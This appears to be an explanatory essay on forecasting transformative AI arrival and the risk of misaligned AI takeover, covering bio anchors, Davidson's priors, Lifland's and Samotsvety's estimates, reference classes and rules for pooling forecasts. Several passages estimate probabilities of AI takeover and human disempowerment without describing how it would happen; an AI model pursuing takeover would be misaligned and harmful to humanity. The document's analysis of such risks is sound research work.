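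The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model depended on the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that AGI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's Law fails. This is a good reply about the next twenty years, but a much weaker defense of the evolution anchor, which needs hardware to keep improving for most of the century.

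*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) objects to the anchor itself because more than 90% of the computation in the estimate took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms. What happened inside individual worms has no bearing on how humans evolved, so on this view the total is meaningless. This objection is stronger against using the anchor as a best guess than against using it as a bound, because counting irrelevant worms raises the estimated computing requirement and makes the predicted date later.

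A more serious problem with the bound is that the estimate counts the computation in animals' brains but leaves out the environment in which they competed, and natural selection needed both. A developer with 10⁴¹ FLOP would still have to find or build an environment that selected for intelligence. Karnofsky acknowledged that setting up suitable training might be prohibitively difficult. The anchor's 50% therefore assumes that this much computation would be enough to produce TAI. Someone who was 80% confident of that, and who gave TAI no chance otherwise, would put the probability at 40%.

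Critics also disliked how the report combined its anchors. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft, objected in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* that it gave weight to several frameworks that contradict one another. The reply to Alexander compares this to an economic forecast that includes both the return of Christ and the arrival of helpful aliens. The two extremes might cancel out, but nobody would trust the middle of the forecast. Alexander argues in the report's defence that the median barely moves if you drop every anchor except a human-sized brain learning tasks of hours to days. This defence works better for the median than for the 2100 figure, which depends more on how much probability Cotra gave to the most demanding anchors.

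### Estimating from years without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Every year this person learned how much effort and computation went into AI, and that AGI still did not exist. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. The paper asks what this person should believe about the future.

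A traditional answer uses Laplace's rule of succession. Each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and before the first trial every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures, the probability of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project.

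Davidson's solution was to choose a lower probability for the first trial. If this is 1/N, then in his preferred version of the rule the estimate after n failures is:

P(success in the next year) = 1 / (N + n)

His central value for N was 300. The annual chance therefore starts at 1/300 and falls to 1/364 after 64 failures. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives a simple formula for the probability of success within the next m years:

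P(success within m years) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, the probability is 16/379, or about 4%, which matches Davidson's result. For the 80 years to 2100, it is 80/443, or 18%. The result depends heavily on N. The probability by 2100 is 7% if N is 1,000 and 33% if N is 100.

Davidson chose N by looking at reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and the 11 examples he listed had a median completion time of 75 years. Another was technologies that transformed work and society. He thought N should be between 100 and 1,000, but called all his arguments for this fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

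A calendar year may also be the wrong unit for a trial. AI research used far more people and computers in 2020 than in 1960, so Davidson tried defining trials by growth in researcher-years or computation. Because both were growing quickly, the coming years would contain many trials. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and to 15% with computation.

For his final estimate, he started with 30% weight on each of the three units and 10% on AGI being impossible, then shifted weight away from any version that implied AGI was likely by 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2100 figure was 5% with his low-end inputs and 35% with his high-end ones. Like Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40%, this range shows how much the estimate depends on the inputs.

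Suppose that someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and the other 80% to Laplace's rule. Davidson calculated, in the comments on his *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), that by 2020 this person should have been 92% sure that AGI was impossible, leaving only a 1.6% chance of it by 2036. If they had instead started with a first-year chance of 1/100, they should have been only 29% sure that it was impossible, and the chance by 2036 would be 6.3%. The results differ because Laplace's rule gives AGI a higher chance of arriving early, which makes the years of failure stronger evidence that it is impossible.

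In the same discussion, the forecaster Nuño Sempere suspected Davidson of counting the failures to build AGI twice. Davidson had chosen a low starting probability because he classed AGI as highly ambitious, then lowered it further for 64 years of failure. But people call AGI highly ambitious partly because nobody has built it. Davidson replied that automating nearly all labour would already have looked highly ambitious in 1956. He admitted, though, that knowing the outcome might have influenced his choice of starting probability, in which case his estimates were too low.

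The method's main limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI systems were to AGI or how fast they were improving. He said that his figures were not all-things-considered probabilities. In the simple calendar-year version, five more years without AGI lower the probability by 2100 from 18% to 17%, no matter what AI systems learned to do in that time. His 20% is best understood as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the technology, and raising it to 80% requires strong evidence from the technology.

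### Karnofsky's figures for 2036, 2060 and 2100

Karnofsky used Cotra's work and informal reasoning about what it omitted to estimate the probabilities of transformative AI by three dates. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he also said which other estimates he could sympathise with.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Answers he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
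| 2036 | at least 10% | up to 40–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 80–90% |

The last column describes how much disagreement with other people he found reasonable. He was not predicting where his own view would end up.

Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticism of bio anchors. The model treats TAI as the product of one huge training run, but he expected many specialised systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general. It also treats computing power as the only serious obstacle. He still thought the model was useful for judging which probabilities are hard to defend. By 2060, according to the model, developers could afford almost any training run that anyone thought necessary, and they would have had 40 years to work on the other problems. He therefore found it hard to see why anyone would put the probability of TAI by 2060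 below 25%.

He would be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would express that feeling as a probability of 60% to 65%, but here he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. He suspected that bio anchors dated TAI too late, but he deliberately leaned toward later dates. This caution may explain part of the difference between his estimate of two thirds and Cotra's of almost 80%.

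Karnofsky's figures imply that the yearly chance of TAI declines later in the century. If TAI has not arrived by 2036, they imply about a 44% chance that it arrives in the next 24 years, or 2.4% a year. If it has not arrived by 2060, they imply a 33% chance over the next 40 years, or 1% a year. This decline makes sense if computation is abundant by 2060, because some other obstacle would then probably be holding TAI back, and nobody knows how long that would take to overcome.

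### Lifland's additional reasons

Lifland had two further reasons for a high estimate in 2022. One was that Cotra had described a concrete way to build TAI, called human feedback on diverse tasks. Developers would train a model to do many useful things on a computer, with people rating the results, and the model would pick up general skills. Lifland doubted this would work without many setbacks, and gave TAI a 10% to 15% chance within ten years. But 80 years seemed a very long time to refine the techniques and add data and computing power.

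A constant 10% to 15% chance per decade would give a total chance of 56% to 72% by 2100. Lifland's 80% estimate therefore requires the chance to rise in later decades. His other reason for the estimate was that AI was already speeding up AI research a little, which could make the chance rise as better tools sped up the research that produces the next generation of tools. Nvidia had used AI to improve the design of its chips, and language models were making Google's programmers slightly more productive. He also cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo's point that evolution never optimised humans for AI research, so that research might be easier to automate than tasks people find effortless.

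He also noted that most reviewers of Carlsmith's report, including some who were sceptical about takeover, put the probability of APS systems by 2070 above 50%. The next part describes how he used this evidence to reach his estimate of 80%.

### How the compute forecast turned out

Cotra's model predicted that progress would come mainly from training with more computation, and that is broadly what happened. Her dates were probably too late because the inputs grew faster than she expected. Astral Codex Ten compares her assumptions with later measurements from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. She expected "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. *Takeoff speeds update*, which also uses Epoch's data, shows a similarly large error in an earlier model of Davidson's, which had growth of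 about 2.5-fold a year compared with a measured rate of about 12-fold.

Most of it came from algorithms. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while the later measurements show their efficiency tripling each year. Her main source, a paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition, found that by 2019 a model could match a well-known system from 2012 with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow test than on a broad ability. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks at the frontier, where more improvements remain. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

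A simplified calculation shows why this greatly affects the estimated arrival date of transformative AI but has little effect on the probability that it arrives by 2100. The calculation assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of 10¹² from its 2020 level, roughly the increase Alexander has in mind, and that it grows at a constant rate.

| Growth per year | Years needed | Year reached |
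|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 82 | 2102 |
| 2-fold | 40 | 2060 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Tripling annual growth in computation from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold brings the date forward by ten years. But even if computation only doubled every year, there would be enough by 2060, so a large error in the growth rate could leave the forecast for 2100 unchanged if the rest of the model is right. The remaining doubt about 2100 is mostly whether growth will continue and whether computation is enough to produce transformative AI.

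Davidson's later models show something similar. His 2023 version, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043, and using Epoch's measurements in the model moved it to 2030. Yet *Monte Carlo analysis*, which runs a version of this model many times with Davidson's own inputs, gives an 89% chance of full automation of the economy before 2100. Full automation is a more demanding event than TAI, and the figure is only about ten percentage points above Cotra's. Faster growth also strengthens Karnofsky's argument about 2060, since it makes computation abundant sooner and leaves more time for the other problems.

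Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as the current median date. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued that the model was too confident because it used single values for important inputs like algorithmic progress. Alexander thinks that formally testing a range of values for these inputs might have shown how much the model's results depended on them.

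People still disagree about whether Cotra's model was right except for one number. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that some new approach would make it obsolete. Alexander sees no such approach so far, but *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that one emerged when developers began using much more computation for each answer. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. If that is right, some recent progress came from a source that the model did not include. This would support earlier dates for transformative AI, but it would also make the forecast's success weaker evidence for the theory behind it.

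### Task horizons and AI's share of AI research

Cotra was uncertain about the length of tasks, which researchers can now measure. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

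These results count against the idea that AI trained with today's methods can handle only brief tasks. They also support Lifland's view that training on many kinds of computer work could produce general skills. They don't show that a model can replace an employee who works for 16 hours, since the tasks are mostly in software and the model fails half of them. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, estimates that serious self-improvement requires a horizon of a few weeks to a few months.

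Some newer models use the horizon in place of Cotra's comparison with the brain. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by AI Futures, describes one that uses METR's measurements to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need. The group defines this as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. This approach relies on a trend in observed performance instead of a guess about biology, but the forecaster still has to guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

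AI also does far more AI research than it did in 2022. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The figure is good evidence that the feedback Lifland described exists, though a company's rating of its own product deserves some caution.

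For the feedback to sustain itself, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating, even if developers stopped adding chips and money. So far there is little sign of this. Epoch AI (September 2026) found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 15 in an earlier Epoch estimate that used data to the end of 2025. If AI's growing share of the work were already accelerating progress overall, the index should have started to rise faster.

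Part of the explanation may be that some research is much harder to automate than the rest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both of the agents' results. Two cases are very few, and a few months may be too short for automation to affect a capability index. But for now, progress depends on people choosing what to work on and on companies buying more hardware. In Alexander's figures, the physical computation used for training grows about 3.6-fold a year.

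### How TAI could fail to arrive by 2100

That growth can't continue for the rest of the century. A budget that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, and once a single training run costs a noticeable share of the world's output, budgets can grow only about as fast as the economy. If TAI hasn't arrived by then, progress will depend on cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which may also slow. Davidson's version that counts growth in computation as trials would also give much weaker support for TAI arriving in later decades, because each would contain fewer trials. The fast growth of the early 2020s therefore makes an early arrival more likely, but is weaker evidence about later decades.

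Abundant computation might also not be enough. In the discussion of the reply to Alexander, one commenter claimed that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is currently 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than the initial training on text. The commenter also thought that the resulting skills were more uneven and less general than people had expected, and that letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a human. These are one commenter's estimates and may date quickly. But Karnofsky took seriously the underlying worry that nobody will find a way to give an AI enough useful practice at some important tasks.

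Many sceptics have argued that AI systems only recognise patterns and that real understanding will require new ideas. Karnofsky thought this might be correct but wouldn't bet on it. He was unimpressed by past predictions of what such systems could never do. He also pointed out that the need for a breakthrough would cause a long delay only if researchers couldn't make that breakthrough in the coming decades. This is a strong reply about 2100, since a well-funded field would have more than 70 years to find the missing ideas. It would be less persuasive if the field lost its funding after a long period of disappointment.

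MacAskill was more pessimistic about TAI, and Lifland inferred from his figures that he gave it only about a 33% chance by 2100. MacAskill gave a 35% chance to stagnation, meaning a slowdown in economic growth not caused by a global catastrophe. Both figures reflect his argument that discoveries get harder to make as a field uses up the easy ones. He estimated that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, while yearly productivity growth has stayed the same or fallen slightly. A given amount of research would then add at most one five-hundredth as much to growth as it did in 1800. If AI research follows this pattern, automated researchers might only offset the increasing difficulty.

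Lifland gave stagnation a 5% chance. He accepted that discoveries become harder within an established approach, but argued that a new approach brings a new supply of easy ones, as had just happened with large language models. He also doubted that economic statistics captured the value of software and the internet. Measurements since 2022 favour him on AI specifically, because algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra expected. But they cover only a few years of a young, fast-growing approach, so they are weak evidence against MacAskill's argument, which is about what happens as an approach ages.

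Governments could also deliberately slow AI down. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a post about Cotra's 2022 revision, expected people to try to regulate AI once it began to affect their lives. Covid-19 restrictions faded quickly, but the commenter guessed that rules on manufacturing particular technologies have usually lasted longer. To delay TAI past 2100, rules on AI would have to survive many changes of government and apply in every country able to build it. If computation keeps getting cheaper and algorithms more efficient, more countries will be able to.

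## Combining arguments and forecasters into one number

To combine such different kinds of evidence into a percentage, someone has to decide how much each piece counts. Individuals usually weigh arguments in their heads, while forecasting groups usually combine their members' answers with a formula.

### How Lifland reached 80%

Lifland's best guess for the probability of TAI by 2100 was 80%, which he reached by "mashing all these intuitions together". He treated 50% as a conservative lower bound because of the evolution anchor, and he had his own reasons for thinking TAI might come much sooner. He also considered that many of the most reasonable people who had thought hard about the question put the probability at 67% or more, but he gave some weight to "us being very mistaken".

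He published no weights. A weighted average is one way to make the combining explicit, with each consideration given a probability and a share of the total weight. The weights in this table and most of the probabilities are invented, but the 33% is the figure Lifland attributed to MacAskill.

| Consideration | Weight | Probability of TAI by 2100 on this consideration alone | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
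| His own reasons for earlier dates | 50% | 95% | 47.5 points |
| The views of people he respected | 30% | 80% | 24 points |
| The evolution anchor | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| Being badly mistaken | 10% | 33% | 3.3 points |
| Total | 100% | | 79.8% |

An average cannot exceed its highest input, so if 50% and 33% are among the inputs and the result is 80%, another input must be well above 80%. Lifland never said what it was. The only number he gave for his own reasons was a 10% to 15% chance within ten years, which at a constant rate implies at most 72% by 2100. Replacing 95% with 72% lowers the total to 68%.

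Two of the inputs are also lower bounds, which are awkward to average. The evolution anchor was meant only to rule out answers below 50%, but averaging it in pulls down higher answers. If we remove it and share its weight among the other three inputs, the total rises to 83%. The respected people gave "at least 67%", but their entry in the table is 80%. Using 67% would lower the total to 76%.

The inputs overlap too. Cotra's report supplied the evolution anchor, Karnofsky based his two-thirds estimate largely on the same report, and one of Lifland's reasons was Cotra's story about human feedback. Three of the four rows therefore depend partly on Cotra's work. Lifland noticed a related problem. He thought Karnofsky expected TAI later than almost all the people closest to being experts on AI forecasting, but added that selection effects were present. Someone who expects TAI soon is more likely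 to spend years forecasting it.

Averaging may not be the right operation. Suppose Lifland started at 50%, or odds of 1:1, and his own reasons doubled the odds to 2:1, or 67%. If other people's agreement was separate evidence of the same strength, it would double the odds again to 4:1, or 80%. This calculation doesn't need the 95% input, but it only works if the other people had different reasons from his. If the same arguments persuaded everyone, the second doubling would count them twice, and the answer should have stayed at 67%. What Lifland wrote is consistent with both averaging and multiplying the odds.

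Epoch AI reviewed five published forecasts of TAI from models and five from human judgement, according to *Future Matters #7*, an issue of a newsletter about the long-term future. The review pools each set using weights chosen by Epoch's members. These weights are as subjective as Lifland's, but visitors to the website can enter their own and see how much the result changes.

### Adjusting for what other people think

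A simple way to turn an independent impression, such as Lifland's product of six factors, into an all-things-considered view is another weighted average:

adjusted estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × other people's average

Here w is the weight given to other people. Publishing the unadjusted number as well is helpful because adjusted numbers can make agreement look stronger than it is. If one person works out an estimate of 60% and nine others adopt it out of respect, a survey will show ten people in agreement, though only one of them has studied the question.

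Lifland's multiplication error gave him 44%, which he lowered to 40% because of other people's views. When he corrected the 44% to 35%, he didn't lower it again, although those views hadn't changed. The same reduction would have given about 31% or 32%.

The two adjustments would be consistent if other people's average was 35% and Lifland gave it a weight of four ninths, because the formula then turns 44% into 40% and leaves 35% unchanged. But he described no such calculation. More likely, he had a rough sense of where he wanted to end up, and 35% was close enough. The adjustment was probably not precise to within four points, so the difference between his 35% and somebody else's 31% is not very meaningful.

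Other people's opinions had also affected the number Lifland called independent. Before the review, he had discussed Carlsmith's report with the other members of Samotsvety, expecting a lot of scepticism. Almost all of them gave at least 5% to disempowerment by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. Lifland wrote that he had "updated some" on this, evidently upward, even though 5% and 10% are far below his own figure. That can be reasonable, because their estimates were higher than he had expected.

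Three days after the correction, he published Samotsvety's pooled estimate of 25% and added it to his review, but kept his own estimate at 35%. Giving the group a weight of 20% would have taken him to 33%, and a weight of half would have taken him to 30%. He was entitled to give it less, since he thought people who had spent years on the subject deserved more weight than general forecasters, and his own answer was probably part of the 25% already. (He thanked ten people for the group's eleven forecasts.)

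A commenter on the review, jtm, worried that people rely too heavily on numbers like these once they circulate. jtm thought this had happened with Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six total existential risk over the next century, which people had anchored on too early and relied on more than such a speculative estimate justified. Lifland agreed that this was a substantial drawback of publishing estimates, and said that readers had taken numbers in one of his own earlier posts more seriously than he intended. He still wanted people to publish their numbers, but to say how fragile they were, point out how much reasonable people disagreed, and ask others not to cite the weakest ones.

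### Whose opinion should count

Lifland published a ranking of whose forecasts of existential risk from AI he would give weight to, to the extent that he deferred to anyone. From most to least, the ranking was:

1. individuals with great judgement who had spent a very long time on forecasting this risk, such as Cotra and Carlsmith
2. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts
3. the pooled forecasts of superforecasters
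4. AI experts with great judgement who had not spent much time on forecasting this risk
5. everything else, which he gave little weight

He admitted he was biased about the order of the second and third, but personal experience made him fairly confident in it. He was least sure about the fourth, which he could imagine moving up to second.

The last group includes surveys of AI researchers and Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts. Lifland thought most AI experts had incoherent views on the subject because they did not consider it their job to forecast what very powerful AI would do. He guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's report, since the site rewards quick answers to many questions. This judgement makes a large difference because Metaculus questions at the time implied a risk of AI catastrophe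 of roughly 2% to 2.5%, about a tenth of Samotsvety's figure for takeover. Metaculus also cannot reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction.

Time spent on a question is a sensible reason to trust someone, but people who think the risk is negligible seldom spend years estimating it, so this test favors those who think the risk is higher. The ranking also gives an order without any weights, so it cannot produce an all-things-considered estimate. The people who have thought longest about the risk also disagree widely. Carlsmith was at more than 10% by 2070 and Kokotajlo at 65%, so the estimate depends mostly on how one chooses between people whom the ranking would treat alike.

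### Starting from many reference classes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Zach Freitas-Groff, uses a more formal approach that starts with past events instead of opinions. Freitas-Groff collected dozens of benchmarks from several reference classes, gave each a weight, and published them in a spreadsheet. By contrast, when Lifland and titotal argued about disempowerment, each proposed reference classes that favoured his own side.

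He assumed that superhuman AGI would be invented, then estimated the probability that it would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's available resources that it would capture, which he called takeover. He argued that existential risk should fall between the two, because the extinction estimate leaves out permanent disempowerment, while an AI that controlled many resources might use them to benefit humanity.

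The table gives some of his extinction figures for the first fifty years after such an AI appears.

| Reference class | What it counts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Other species that die out | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Chance that one causes extinction | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | Products with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.06% |
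| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All extinction classes, weighted | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

The first row depends heavily on a judgement about which species to count. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no such extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape species is 6.25%. Across all 450 or so primate species, the average is 0.11%. He included all three figures.

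The row on inventions has a different difficulty, because no invention has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff used a statistical rule similar to Laplace's. After n threatening inventions that turned out not to cause extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is:

0.5 / (n + 1)

Seven such inventions would give 6.25%, and fifty would give about 1%. The estimate depends on how many inventions one thinks looked threatening beforehand and on the starting assumption behind the 0.5.

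Freitas-Groff weighted the benchmarks equally by default, but gave less weight to those that largely duplicated each other and more to those he found especially convincing. Among the classes, he gave the most weight to intelligent species and the next most to known extinction threats. The combined probability of extinction was between 0.03% and 4%, depending on the type of mean, and the AI's expected share of resources was between 16% and 26%. He concluded that reference classes give a reason for concern that doesn't rest on speculation, but that most of them don't support odds of doom above one half.

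These figures assume that superhuman AGI exists, so the closest comparison is with Lifland's implied 44% chance of takeover given capable AI, which is higher than both ranges. The comparison is rough because a share of resources is not a probability. An AI certain to control a fifth of the economy would count as 20% in this method, even if it had no chance of disempowering anyone. Freitas-Groff also meant his figures as a starting point for people to adjust in light of other arguments.

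Some of the arithmetic looks wrong. For the share of the economy that AI might automate, the lowest estimate in the class is 34.3%, but the weighted mean is 30.5%. A mean cannot be lower than all of its inputs, so the weights probably don't add up to one. Freitas-Groff described the work as rough and non-academic, and the mistake is easy to find because he showed the inputs.

He also discussed the complaint that this kind of forecasting ends in "reference-class tennis", in which each side insists on its favourite comparison. He replied that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least reveals which ones a person must rely on to get a high or low number. His results usefully show that concern about AI rises with the weight given to what humans did to other animals. But his overall extinction figure also changes by a factor of more than 100 depending on whether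 he uses an arithmetic or a geometric mean, and anyone combining a group's forecasts has to make the same choice.

### The Samotsvety forecasts of September 2022

Samotsvety's forecasts began when Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, asked in the comments on Lifland's review whether the group had its own numbers for AI timelines and takeover. The FTX Foundation separately sent three questions. Lifland surveyed the group and published the pooled answers on 9 September 2022.

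For each question, he removed the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. He also calculated separate results for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI takeover a leading threat.

| Question | All 11 forecasters | The 5 not previously highly engaged | Spread across forecasters |
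|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| TAI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

The five gave lower probabilities for both kinds of catastrophe, but higher ones for TAI and AGI by 2100. Dividing the takeover figure by the TAI figure gives about 16% for the five and 31% for the whole group. The five therefore gave lower probabilities of catastrophe because they expected people to handle powerful AI better, or expected it to be less dangerous, not because they were sceptical about AI becoming powerful this century.

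These two ratios are only approximate, because dividing one pooled estimate by another usually doesn't give the pooled conditional estimate. Suppose one forecaster gives TAI 90% and a 10% chance of takeover if it arrives, and a second gives TAI 50% and an 80% chance of takeover if it arrives. Their overall takeover estimates are 9% and 40%. Pooling the odds gives 75% for TAI and 20% for takeover, which implies a conditional probability of 27%, but pooling the two conditional estimates directly gives 40%. Anyone who wants to know what a group thinks will happen after TAI arrives should ask that question separately.

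Lifland couldn't publish the forecasters' reasons because they didn't have time to write them up. This is a serious gap when the answers range from 3% to 91.5%. Readers can't tell whether the forecaster who answered 3% expected alignment to be easy, thought humans would stay in control of misaligned systems, or had some other reason.

### Three ways to pool the same answers

To pool odds geometrically, turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root for n forecasters, and turn the result back into a probability:

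pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Take five invented answers to the takeover question: 3%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 91.5%. Their odds are about 0.031, 0.176, 0.333, 0.667 and 10.8.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop the highest and lowest, then pool the odds | 25% |
| Pool the odds of all five | 30% |
| Take a plain average of all five probabilities | 35% |

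The first rule multiplies odds of 0.176, 0.333 and 0.667 to get 0.039, then takes the cube root to get odds of 0.34, or a probability of 25%. Adding the extremes back raises the result because the odds for 91.5% are about 32 times higher than 0.34, while the odds for 3% are only 11 times lower. The plain average is higher still because 91.5% is so many percentage points above the other answers. The choice of rule alone moves the group's estimate by ten points, the same as the difference between Samotsvety's estimate and Lifland's.

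One argument for combining forecasts with the geometric mean of their odds is that the result doesn't depend on whether you ask if something will happen or if it won't. The LessWrong discussion *aggregating forecasts* gives the example of two people who put the chance of rain at 80% and 99%. Their odds are 4:1 and 99:1, which combine to a 95.2% chance of rain, and combining their odds against rain gives 4.8%. The geometric means of the raw probabilities would be 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which add up to only 93.5%. A plain average of the probabilities also avoids this problem.

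Pooling odds also gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling, as long as they agree on how much it should change the odds. Suppose two forecasters are at 20% and 50%, and both agree that a new discovery should double the odds. If they update first, to 33% and 67%, and then pool, they get 50%. If they pool first, to 33%, and then double the odds, they also get 50%. With a plain average, updating first gives 50% and updating afterwards gives 52%. The gap is small here but can grow when the forecasts are more extreme.

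In a comparison of about 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical questions, pooled odds were more accurate than the plain average or the median. They also beat both on roughly 850 resolved Metaculus questions, although giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than changing the rule did. These were mostly questions that could be settled within a few years, where a confident forecaster often knows something that others do not. It is less clear that someone who gives takeover a 0.1% chance knows more than someone who gives it 20%.

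The case for a plain average is strongest when you think one forecaster is right but can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a layperson who hears two experts put an event at 1% and 10% and has no reason to trust one over the other. If each expert is equally likely to have the correct probability, the chance of the event is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. Averaging the log odds gives 3.2%, which is too low on that assumption.

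A single answer close to zero can also pull pooled odds down sharply. The 2070 totals from the eight reviewers of Carlsmith's report whose answers appear earlier pool to about 1%, but they would pool to 4.3% without Thorstad's 0.00002%. If he had answered exactly zero, the pooled result would have been zero whatever the other seven answered. The plain average of the eight totals is 12%, and leaving Thorstad out barely changes it. The average is instead sensitive to high answers, and falls to about 4% without Kokotajlo's 65%.

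The choice of method can change a decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 2%, the plain average of the eight reviewers' estimates would justify it, but the pooled odds would not. Anyone who thinks Thorstad might be wrong has good reason not to let his answer outweigh the others.

Dropping the highest and lowest answers, as Lifland did, limits this power. It protects the result from typing errors, misread questions and people who don't take the survey seriously. For the eight reviewers, it removes Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's answers and gives 2.4%. But the person with the most extreme answer may also understand the subject best, and the rule excludes that answer regardless of the reasons for it. It also leaves few answers in a small group. Lifland used the same rule throughout, so the 14% from Samotsvety's five less engaged members comes from only three answers.

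Some forecasters also "extremize" a pooled answer, meaning they push it further from 50%, because people who each have different evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. In the earlier example of TAI at 67%, two people with separate reasons should reach 80% together. Any kind of average leaves them at 67%, but squaring the pooled odds gives 80%. Squaring Samotsvety's takeover odds of 1:3, however, would give 1:9 and lower 25% to 10%, which could be the wrong direction. Suppose two people both started at 10% and separate evidence then raised each of them to 25%. Each would have tripled the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, so together they should triple them twice, to 1:1, or 50%. The right correction therefore depends on where people started and how much of their evidence they shared.

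Which of the three rules in the table to use depends on why the forecasters disagree. Pooling odds makes sense if they have all considered one another's arguments and weigh them differently, while a plain average makes more sense if they hold rival theories, only one of which can be true. Samotsvety's members had discussed the arguments together, which favours pooling their odds. But their estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%, which suggests that some of them also held incompatible views of how AI would behave. Their 25% is a reasonable summary, and a plain average of the same eleven answers might have been equally reasonable.

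### Selection and shared discussion

No pooling rule can correct for who is in the group. Samotsvety recruited mainly people with strong records on public forecasting sites who also left sensible comments. Some members joined through social connections, and Lifland acknowledged this made the group lean further toward effective altruism. The separate result for the five is a partial check on this, and it suggests the effect could be large for takeover. Five people are too few to show how large, and several of them had become more involved in the movement after joining.

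*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that Samotsvety's members are more selected for interest in AI than superforecasters are. It adds that all such groups choose members for their skill at predicting current events over short periods, which may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. About five of Samotsvety's forecasters had some expertise in AI, which may help with this problem but also makes them less typical of good forecasters.

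The members had also gone through Carlsmith's report together, section by section, in a few weekly meetings. Most had read it, though some had only skimmed it or watched a presentation. Discussion helps people correct misunderstandings and share what they know, but it also means that eleven forecasters can make the same mistake, for example if the report leaves out an important consideration and nobody notices.

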